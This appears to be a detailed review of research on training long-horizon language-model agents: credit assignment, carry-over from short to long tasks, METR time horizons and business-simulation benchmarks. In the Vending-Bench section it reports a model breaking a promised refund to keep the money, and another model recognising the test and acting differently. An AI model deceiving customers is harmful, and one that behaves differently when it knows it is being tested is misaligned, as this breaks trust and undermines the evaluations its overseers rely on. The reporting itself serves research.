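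With only eight continuations, the estimated difference in this case has a standard error of about 24 points, so an important decision can easily look useless. A stretch with no effect can also look useful. If the agent succeeded 40% of the time either way, chance would produce a positive difference about 40% of the time. ProVer ignores negative differences, so these errors don't cancel out. Choosing the stretch carefully helps. On a test of answering questions by searching, 19.5% of randomly chosen stretches showed a positive difference, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% of those a language model chose.

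ProVer raised the average score over three tests from 54.1% to 59.4% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 60.1% to 64.4% for one with 4 billion. Jung and colleagues also ran the most useful control in this group of papers, giving ordinary GRPO as many additional runs as ProVer used. The additional runs didn't improve GRPO's average score, so more experience alone doesn't explain ProVer's gain.

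*ProbePO* applies a similar idea to reasoning by measuring the chance of success at a few points in a partial solution. Some rewards contain information about credit that GRPO discards. *VICT* (2026) describes tracing each part of an automatic check back to the actions that satisfied it. For a flight booking, separate checks might cover the route, the budget and whether the booking went through. In the running example, the failed test concerns dates, so the failure can be traced to the code that stores them and then to turn 6.

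### Credit from the model's own citations

Long runs can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so some agents periodically replace their history with a summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to cite the turns that contained the most important evidence whenever it writes a summary, and those turns can get a larger share of the credit.

A model could abuse this by citing everything, so the program compares citations across the group. A turn gets more credit if at least two successful runs cite a similar turn and no failed run does, and more blame if at least two failed runs cite one and no successful run does. If both kinds of run cite it, it gets no adjustment. In the example, turn 6 would get more blame only if the agent cited it in at least two failed runs. An agent that never realised the time zone was important might leave it out of its summary,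 and the mistake would keep the same −0.82 as everything else.

Yin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer. An 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 answered 27.7% correctly when trained with GRPO and 40.6% when trained with Self-Credit. For a 32-billion-parameter version, the scores were 33.3% and 47.0%. Part of the gain came from the summaries, which the GRPO agents didn't have. Agents trained to summarise without citations scored 32.1% at the smaller size and 36.9% at the larger, so the credit rule probably accounts for 8 to 10 points of the gain.

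The additional blame was particularly important. Without it, accuracy fell to 26.5% for the smaller model and 34.9% for the larger one, and the smaller model searched excessively without settling on an answer. The test set had only 83 questions, so each was worth 1.2 percentage points and the exact margins are uncertain. The trained agents averaged almost 40 turns per question, compared with 11 to 13 under GRPO, making this the longest of these tests.

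### Mixing run-level and step-level credit

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on GiGPO, an earlier method that compares runs that pass through the same situation. After the mistake in the example, only 1 run in 10 succeeds, so failure is already likely and later turns deserve little blame. If the runs continued to share situations, GiGPO would give those turns −0.33. Turn 6 would still get −0.82, because the agent had a 40% chance of success before making that choice.

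Few runs share each situation, so these step-level comparisons are noisy. The new method, GACA, mixes them with the run-level advantage in proportions that vary from turn to turn, depending on how surprising the response was. A response is surprising if the model had assigned a low probability to the words it wrote. The step-level comparison gets a weight of 75% when a response was about as surprising as the average response in its run, and 100% when it was at least twice as surprising. With a 75% weight, the turns after the mistake would get about −0.45.

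Surprise helps identify turns where the model could have acted differently. When the researchers sampled new responses, the action changed 17.9% of the time at the more surprising turns and 10.4% of the time at the less surprising ones. Shuffling the weights among the turns of a run reduced success on ALFWorld from 96.9% to 88.5%. But a model can make a serious mistake confidently, and GACA would then rely more on the run-level advantage it was supposed to improve on.

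### How large the gains are

The table gives the success rates the papers report after ordinary GRPO and after each method. All the models are from the Qwen family.

| Method | Parameters | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 1.5 billion | 72.8% → 87.0% | 56.8% → 68.5% |
| HCAPO | 7 billion | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 1.5 billion | 71.1% → 95.7% | 64.1% → 81.3% |
| GraphHCA | 7 billion | 73.4% → 96.9% | 75.4% → 82.4% |
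| ProVer | 2 billion | 84.1% → 90.8% | 42.5% → 47.7% |
| ProVer | 4 billion | 93.8% → 98.3% | 45.7% → 47.9% |
| GACA | 1.5 billion | 72.8% → 96.9% | 56.8% → 81.0% |
| GACA | 7 billion | 77.6% → 98.2% | 66.1% → 83.6% |

Every method beats GRPO in every setting, but the sizes of the gains are less reliable than they look. For the same 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GRPO scores 66.1% in one paper and 75.4% in Zhu and colleagues' paper. This 9.3-point difference is larger than the gain from either HCAPO or GraphHCA at that model size. HCAPO's score of 73.8% is also lower than the higher of the two GRPO scores.

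The GACA comparison probably exaggerates the gain the most. Its GRPO scores come from another paper, while the GACA score for the smaller model on ALFWorld is the best of 60 evaluations during a single training run. When the researchers used only run-level credit in their own set-up, that model reached 85.9%. GACA improved on that score by about 11 points, compared with 24 points over the GRPO score from the other paper.

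The evidence for finer credit is still fairly strong, since finer credit also helps in well-controlled tests. Some evidence suggests that it matters more on longer tasks. With the smaller model, GraphHCA's largest leads over earlier step-level methods were 13.7 and 9.2 points, on the two types of household task that take the most steps. Scores on ALFWorld are near 100%, which leaves little room to compare the methods further.

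It is less clear how much of this would carry over to the largest models. Xiaomi's training runs averaged more than 100,000 tokens, and software projects don't return to identical situations the way a simulated kitchen does. Developers have also made a lot of progress on long tasks with fairly crude credit assignment, so better methods may mainly make such training cheaper.

### The wait for the result

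All these methods reduce the problems caused by step delay, but none shortens resolution delay. HCAPO has to show the model how the run ended, and GraphHCA, Self-Credit and the advantages that GACA mixes all compare successes with failures. In the tests, these outcomes were known almost immediately. Producing a batch of runs for GraphHCA took about three minutes, and a full training step with GACA took about six.

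Suppose the tests in the example had passed, and the missing time zone was discovered only when the shop opened a branch abroad a year later. None of the methods could assign any blame to turn 6 before then. ProVer would take even longer, because it would then have to restore the shop to its state at turn 6, start new continuations and wait another year for their results. This would be possible only in a simulation, since nobody can restore a real shop and its customers to an earlier state.

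Better credit assignment could reduce the number of slow results that training needs. GraphHCA reached GRPO's final score in about a third of the training steps. Suppose a developer needs 25,000 results and runs 10,000 environments at a time, each taking 90 days to return one. A similar saving would bring the number needed below 10,000, so training could stop after the first batch, on day 90. Better credit assignment couldn't shorten the wait any further, because no results arrive before then.

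Slow results also tend to have more causes. The test in the example depends almost entirely on what the agent did in its 50 turns. A year later, the state of the shop's software also depends on other programmers, new suppliers and changes in what customers want. A decision that changed the test result by 60 points might change the later result by 5, and detecting an effect that small takes about 1,500 results instead of 7.

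## Do skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones?

If a model could learn the same skills on short tasks, developers would need few long ones in training. Researchers can test this by training small models on tasks of a controlled length and then testing them on longer ones. In these experiments, skills carry over to somewhat longer tasks if the training tasks already require the model to build on its earlier results. It is harder to say how much this explains the progress of the leading models, because outsiders don't know what those models trained on.

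### Chains of school maths problems

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds long problems by linking word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, so that each one depends on the answer to the one before. In the paper's example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and after counting her savings and gifts she needs $5 more. James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year, which is 1,040.

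The model receives the whole chain in one prompt and earns a reward only if the last answer is right. The researchers can therefore make chains of any length without writing new problems or grading the steps.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 with a variant of GRPO, in five stages of 200 training steps. The first stage used single problems, the second chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. For comparison, they trained other models with the same amount of compute on single problems alone, chains of five alone, and a random mixture of lengths. The table shows the percentage of chains each model solved.

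| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Random lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Increasing lengths | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

Practice on single problems barely helped with chains. Practising only chains of five made the model worse at them, probably because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. Only training on gradually longer chains helped at every length, including chains of six, which the model never saw in training. For chains of three, four and five, at least half of the gain came before the model had practised that length. After training on chains of up to four problems, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five, and the final stage added only 0.6 points.

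If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 68.5% of chained pairs, but the untrained model solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of earlier answers. Part of the shortfall may also arise because inserting an earlier answer can put an awkward number into an easy problem.

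Comparing success rates across chain lengths also gives a rough idea of what carried over. Before training, the model solved chains of three problems 57% as often as chains of two. Training on chains of two raised both success rates, but the ratio fell to 51%, so the model was reaching the third problem more often without getting better at it. Training on chains of three raised the ratio to 67%. The last stage brought no similar improvement on the fifth problem.

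### Short tasks as a way to reach long ones

Motwani and colleagues also prove that when the only reward comes at the end, the number of runs needed for training grows exponentially with the length of the chain of steps. This is because the strength of the learning signal relative to the noise is proportional to the number of runs times the success rate. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step chain in 1 run out of 1,024, and each additional step doubles the number of runs it needs for a useful update.

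Suppose the model masters each step before training adds the next. To complete all ten steps half the time, it has to get each one right about 93% of the time. When training adds the tenth step, the model already reaches it in most runs, so it gets plenty of useful feedback there. The number of runs needed for a useful update then grows only in proportion to the task's length, as it does when every step is rewarded.

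The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that practice on shorter chains can improve only the chance of reaching a later step, not the skill specific to it. Under these assumptions, short tasks make it practical to train on long ones but don't replace them. Even so, developers may need relatively few long tasks. When the researchers kept the total number of problems fixed but used fewer long chains, the model did nearly as well, though it had to train on more tokens.

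Some of the benefit spread to other kinds of problem. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. The contest has only 30 problems, so the model solved fewer than two more on average. On a test of propositional logic, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. The model improved by about three points on each of two tests of tracking information through long inputs, and got slightly worse at geometry. The method also worked on a larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model.

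*R-Horizon* (2025) describes a similar method of chaining existing problems and reports that models trained on the chains allocate their reasoning better. In both cases, the prompt lists every subproblem in order, so the model never has to decide what to work on next.

### Longer puzzles with the same rules

A chain of five maths problems contains more maths than a chain of two, so the chains differ in more than length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by building tasks that follow the same rules and need the same kind of reasoning but take different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, for instance, they varied the number of empty cells. Their main model had 1.7 billion parameters, according to a note on labindex.

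Increasing task length alone made training severely unstable. Training worked on the two shortest levels and collapsed on the next two, according to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study by Kim and colleagues. They attribute the collapse to rarer successes and to the difficulty of telling which moves caused a failure.

Both of their remedies reduce the number of decisions between rewards:

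- **Larger actions.** The model can fill several cells in one turn. At three cells per turn, a puzzle with 45 empty cells takes 15 turns instead of 45. Letting the model choose how many cells to fill worked better than fixing the number.
- **Subgoals.** The model earns a reward for completing part of the puzzle, such as one of the nine 3×3 blocks.

The plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that the changes stabilised training and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Sudoku suits subgoals unusually well because a program can check a block before the rest of the puzzle is finished, whereas few software designs divide so easily into parts that can be checked separately.

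Models trained in this way also solved longer puzzles than they had practised on. WisPaper describes a model that trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could still solve some with 45. This is probably because stable training made each move more accurate, which matters more as the number of moves grows. But the skill didn't carry over well to puzzles that required a technique missing from training.

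The two studies differ on how useful the shortest tasks are, probably because they used different kinds of task. Even a Sudoku with 20 empty cells makes the model build on its own earlier moves, while a single maths problem gives it no practice at carrying an answer into the next problem. The Sudoku result also covers only a modest increase in length. A puzzle with 45 empty cells is about twice as long as the training puzzles, whereas a month of full-time work is about 160 times as long as a one-hour task.

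### Where the carry-over stops

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from supervised training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to complete four-action workflows perfectly from correct examples, without rewards. It then completed 25% of workflows with eight actions and none with sixteen.

Accumulated mistakes don't fully account for this. Even given a correct record of all earlier steps, the model chose the right next action only 69% of the time in the eight-action workflows and 50% in the sixteen-action ones. Training directly on the longer workflows changed the result. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of the growing amount of material the model had to read, and skills learned from examples may carry over less well than skills learned from rewards. Still, a perfect score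 on short tasks is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do on tasks four times as long.

Researchers who train agents for realistic work often start with short tasks and then lengthen them. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on agents that research questions using text and images, describes training that starts with a low limit on tool calls and expands to 75 turns. In a comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start, the agent did no better at first than one limited to 25, and then got worse. Early in training, an agent that has gone off track mostly uses extra turns to continue in the wrong direction.

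The best length for training attempts depends on the task. *Elastic Horizon* reports that a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, where tasks span several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a test of tool use. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for extremely long tasks that first learned from pieces of long runs and then trained with progressively longer time limits. The agent outperformed strong baselines on very long tasks and also improved on other coding tasks. Because it trained on long tasks as well as short pieces, its results don't show how well it would have done with the short pieces alone.

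### How METR measures a time horizon

The same difficulty affects the evidence from the leading models, which comes mostly from METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for tasks without reliable human results. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve has the form

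$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the success rate is one half. With a horizon of 4 hours and $\beta$ equal to 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. Such tasks contain more decisions than a chain of maths problems, so progress on them is better evidence of skill at long tasks.

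By 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

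Kinniment and colleagues also found gains on tasks that are hard to score, though models remained weak at some of them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

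The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) had estimated that correcting for noise in these times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

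A tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

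### Freelance projects

Agents have also improved at work that no simple program can grade. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

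This is a large improvement on paid work, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on checkable tasks improves only checkable work. However, some of the gain could come from direct practice, because developers do train on some work of this kind. Xiaomi's recipe, for example, included web design with a grader that compared pages. The evaluators also judge the project when it is finished, so their ratings don't measure how well it served the client a year later.

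### What the trends leave open

The time a task takes a human is different from the delay before its reward. A program might check a 27-hour programming task within a minute of the agent finishing it, whereas a company that spends ten minutes choosing a supplier might need two years to find out whether it chose well. So models could reach a time horizon of a thousand hours without ever learning from a result that came long after the task ended.

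The number of hours a task takes a person is also only a rough guide to its step delay for an agent. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and can often write code in one go. At five times human speed, the 27-hour task would take an agent under six hours, so developers could feasibly train on many tasks of that size.

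Skills learned on short tasks may already carry over to longer ones, but developers rarely publish how long their training tasks would take a person. Even Xiaomi's unusually detailed report gives lengths in tokens, and it also describes making tasks longer on purpose. The leading developers may train mainly on tasks of about an hour, with the skills carrying over to tasks of a day. Or they may have lengthened the training tasks as models improved, much as in *Long-MDR*. Either explanation, or a mix of the two, would produce a rising time horizon.

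Better software around the model could also raise scores on long tasks. Chen and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, because a higher score can reflect better tools and memory instead of a better model.

METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in domains other than software, though the horizons themselves differed. This is only weak evidence of carry-over, because developers train on many kinds of work, not just software, and don't disclose the full list. Performance dropped substantially when METR scored agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, so a long horizon on automatically tested tasks overstates how much finished, usable work an agent can do.

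On some tasks, success depends mainly on something other than length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Those failures may have depended more on the kind of task than on its length, as with the Sudoku puzzles that required an unfamiliar technique. In that case, training on longer tasks would help only if those tasks also required the missing skill.

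A developer could measure the carry-over directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing. One copy would train only on tasks that take people less than an hour, and the other would also train on tasks that take a day. The developer would then test both on tasks that take a week. Motwani and colleagues made similar comparisons, but their longest test used chains of eight school maths problems, and their best model solved 2.2% of those chains.

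## Do models act on delayed consequences?

A bug stays in a program until someone fixes it, and a test can expose it. In a business, a bad decision can also change the evidence an agent sees later and the cash it has left to fix the mistake. Suppose shoppers want 18 kilograms of potatoes a day and a shop stocks 9. A buyer who treats the recorded sales of 9 kilograms as the demand will order 9 again, sell out again, and conclude that the forecast was right. Nothing alerts the buyer to the mistake, and the shop has less money for next month's stock because it missed the profit on the other 9 kilograms.

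Because simulated months pass quickly, a simulated business can test how models handle such effects, which METR's software tasks may miss.

### A quarter as a produce buyer

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 simulated days. The wholesaler serves walk-in shoppers and six restaurants and caterers with regular orders. Each morning the model starts a new conversation with access to its own notes and the business's records. It compares suppliers' prices, places orders and updates the notes.

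The model can also switch on *cover* for a customer. If stock runs short, the wholesaler buys that customer's missing goods at a local market that morning, for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Without cover, the customer gets a short delivery. The final score is the change in the business's value over the quarter. It includes a deduction for customers whose orders have shrunk, so a model can't gain by neglecting them in the last few weeks.

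Each of the six businesses comes in three versions, which look identical to the model on the first morning. In a normal quarter, a short delivery costs a small fee and has no effect on later orders. In a customer-loss quarter, customers who receive short deliveries gradually order less. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, their orders fall by two-thirds. In a supplier-shock quarter, customers react the same way, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier also delivers late and cancels more often.

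Bansal and colleagues compared the models with a fixed buying rule that keeps no notes. The rule estimates demand from the past 14 days, corrects for hours when the shelves were empty, and orders enough to last a day and a half past the next delivery. It earned $6,412 per quarter on average. A script based on wholesalers' usual practices earned $10,795, and a program with access to future data earned $16,923.

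Sixteen leading models completed 859 scored quarters. Only three beat the fixed rule on average: GPT-6 Astra with $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon with $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 with $7,275. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, lost $8,667. For some of the buyers, the table shows normal quarters separately from the two kinds of changed quarter.

| Buyer | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
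| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | −$2,465 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | −$3,594 |
| Fixed rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | −$5,459 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | −$7,905 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | −$12,741 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$16,171 |

Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the rule in normal quarters but fell almost $8,000 behind it in changed ones. It ran the business competently when its mistakes had no delayed cost. However, a small difference in the last column doesn't show that a model detected the delayed cost. Gemini 4 Carbon had cover for every customer by day 14 in both normal and customer-loss quarters, so its usual policy may have avoided the cost without the model detecting it.

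### Diagnosis without action

Bansal and colleagues read the notes and reasoning of nine models to see whether they noticed delayed consequences and responded. In 323 quarters, short deliveries reduced customers' later orders. The models wrote down this connection in 69 of those quarters (21.4%), and in only 12 (3.7%) they also protected all six customers within three days of the note. Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it that quickly, and orders from its unprotected customers fell by more than 80%. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on protection until day 71.

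These percentages somewhat understate how well the models did. A model that protected everyone from the first day had few shortfalls to explain and no more cover to add, so its quarters are counted as showing neither diagnosis nor action.

Comparing customer-loss quarters with matched normal quarters, where short deliveries did no lasting harm, is a stricter test of whether models adapt. None of the 15 models with available data raised the share of orders with cover reliably more in customer-loss quarters. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised it by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters but by 26 points in normal ones, so the 13-point rise alone doesn't show that the model learned from losing customers. With 18 quarters of each kind per model, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect, and it also misses anything a model learned before day 14.

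Individual runs show that models can act on delayed consequences. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon covered two of its six customers on day 2. By day 10, the other four had roughly halved their orders, while the covered two were ordering as much as before. The model compared the two groups and covered the remaining four that morning.

Models also often failed to follow their own forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase. It then ordered far less than suppliers were offering and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

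The researchers tested whether this caution was sensible, given that fresh produce spoils and cash is limited. Their simulator can restore any morning and repeat the rest of the quarter under the same conditions. They took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had called for more stock in its notes after a week of serious shortages. The models had raised their orders in only 8 of these cases. Replaying the episodes with the orders the notes called for improved the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so within the simulation the models had ordered too little.

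The reasons for the small orders are harder to establish because several developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning. In 91 cases where the notes of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol included a reason for holding back an order, the summaries never mentioned it. The absence of a reason from a summary is therefore weak evidence that the model overlooked it.

### Training on the end of the quarter

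Bansal and colleagues then tried to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to do better. Their earlier experiments had used a quicker reward that scored each morning's onion order by itself. Training reliably raised this daily score, but the value of the business over 90 days fell. The daily score rewarded large onion orders without counting their effects on the rest of the business. Products on the same truck share a delivery fee, today's leftovers affect tomorrow's spoilage, and every purchase draws on the same cash. In early prototypes, the warehouse refused as many as 306 cases of goods in a quarter.

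Training a related model to copy good buyers, using 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs by leading models, didn't work either. When the model took over a run on day 60, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts, mostly because of malformed tool calls, and it never beat the run it was continuing.

The method they settled on uses old runs as starting points. The program picks a morning between day 60 and day 85 of a recorded quarter, restores the business to its state at that moment, and has the model continue to the end four times. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if it finishes with more profit than the recorded run and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

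$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average of the four. If one continuation in four wins, it gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = +3, and each of the others gets −1. As in GRPO, a group teaches nothing if all four win or all four lose. This happened in 8 of the 16 groups.

A reward in dollars worked worse than a pass/fail reward, although it would seem more informative. A continuation that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, which lowered the group's average so much that the three others looked excellent even when they trailed the recorded run by more than $3,000. Under the dollar reward, 69% of continuations from the same starting points finished, compared with 94% under the pass/fail reward. The two methods also scaled their advantages differently, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

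After only 64 continuations, which cost about $606, the team tested the model on a business it hadn't seen. The trained and untrained versions received the same instructions and ran 12 quarters each.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times cover was switched off mid-quarter (average) | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
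| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training changed what the model did much more than what it recognised. The untrained model's worst quarter shows why steadiness matters. On day 73 it misread one ordinary onion order, switched off cover 31 times in two days, and left customers 441 kilograms short, which cost $4,177 in lost future orders.

The $1,489 profit gain is uncertain. Its standard error is $1,133, so a 95% interval runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. On the business the team used for development, the trained model's lead depended entirely on one quarter that the untrained model failed to finish.

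The instructions also limit what the experiment can show about learning from delayed consequences. Drawing on earlier runs, the researchers told both versions to cover every customer from the first morning and explained how to correct sales figures for empty shelves. The trained model therefore became better at sticking to a sound policy that it didn't have to discover.

The trained model kept to that policy and protected its customers, but it didn't make the earlier purchases that would have made this affordable. It held less than a day's stock on average while suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver, so it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. For about 90% of the trained model's emergency spending, a wholesaler had been offering the same goods on credit. In 5 of the 12 quarters, the model ran out of cash and could no longer cover shortages. Another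 of the researchers' rules, against holding more stock than the model could sell before a price cut, probably contributed.

### Vending machines

The best-known test of this kind is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an older and simpler vending-machine simulation. Each task was easy on its own, but models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. According to *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), this did not happen because the models had filled their context windows.

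Its successor, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and the score is the bank balance at the end. Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra has since averaged $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best of these scores.

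Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5's $11,182. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which beat the fixed rule on SMB Bench, came only twelfth here. The model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it. It suspected that suppliers were fake and treated complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. If suspicion made it cautious, its score is a poor measure of how it would run a business it believed was real.

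Vending-Bench 2 is a good test of whether a model can stay organised for thousands of messages, but it may be a weaker test of whether the model acts on delayed consequences. Andon Labs lists the weather, season, day of the week and price among the factors that determine sales, but not how earlier customers were treated. TechRadar describes Claude Opus 4.6 promising a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then keeping the money because "every dollar matters". A real shop that did this might have lost sales later.

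### A start-up that has to spend first

Investment plays a larger part in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a simulation in which a model runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Advertising and product development cost money immediately, but the resulting subscriptions arrive over weeks or months. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, which slows later growth. The model can't see how satisfied customers are and has to infer it from cancellations, support requests and social media.

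A model that tried to protect its cash from week to week would therefore do badly. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 by day 30 and finished with $12.6 million. Only two of the other 15 models, GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million), ended their best run with more money than they started with. But GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, and GPT-5.5 reached $6.6 million partway through one run and ended it with $33,000.

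Early in the simulation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weaker models did. This suggests that anticipating delayed effects helps, though five models are too few to establish it.

A simple rule with fixed prices and spending finished with $15.8 million, ahead of every model. This comparison is less fair than the one in SMB Bench because the researchers chose the best of 24 versions of the rule on the same random seed the models faced. They also gave the rule the most effective advertising channel for its customers, which the models had to discover themselves.

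Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model they tested finished above its starting balance. They conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even when the goal is near. Another possible reason is that 50 days leaves little time to earn back an investment, since the most successful long run still had large losses on day 30.

### Seeing the problem and choosing the wrong response

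Deb and Krishnan built *STOCKTAKE* to separate failures of diagnosis from failures of action. A model manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems come and go, such as a congested port, a failing supplier or a surge in demand. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, flying it in costs $15, and missing a sale costs $20. Each week the model must write down what it thinks is happening before it can place an order.

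The score compares the model's total cost $C$ with the costs of two other policies:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

The rule tops up stock to a fixed level regardless of warning signs. The reference is a statistical program that uses the same weekly evidence as the model to estimate the probability of each hidden problem. In one case, the rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the rule, the model saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so the model's skill was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

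| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average delay in weeks | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 |

All four models usually named a problem in the week it began, but the two that named problems soonest ended up with higher costs than the rule that used none of the evidence.

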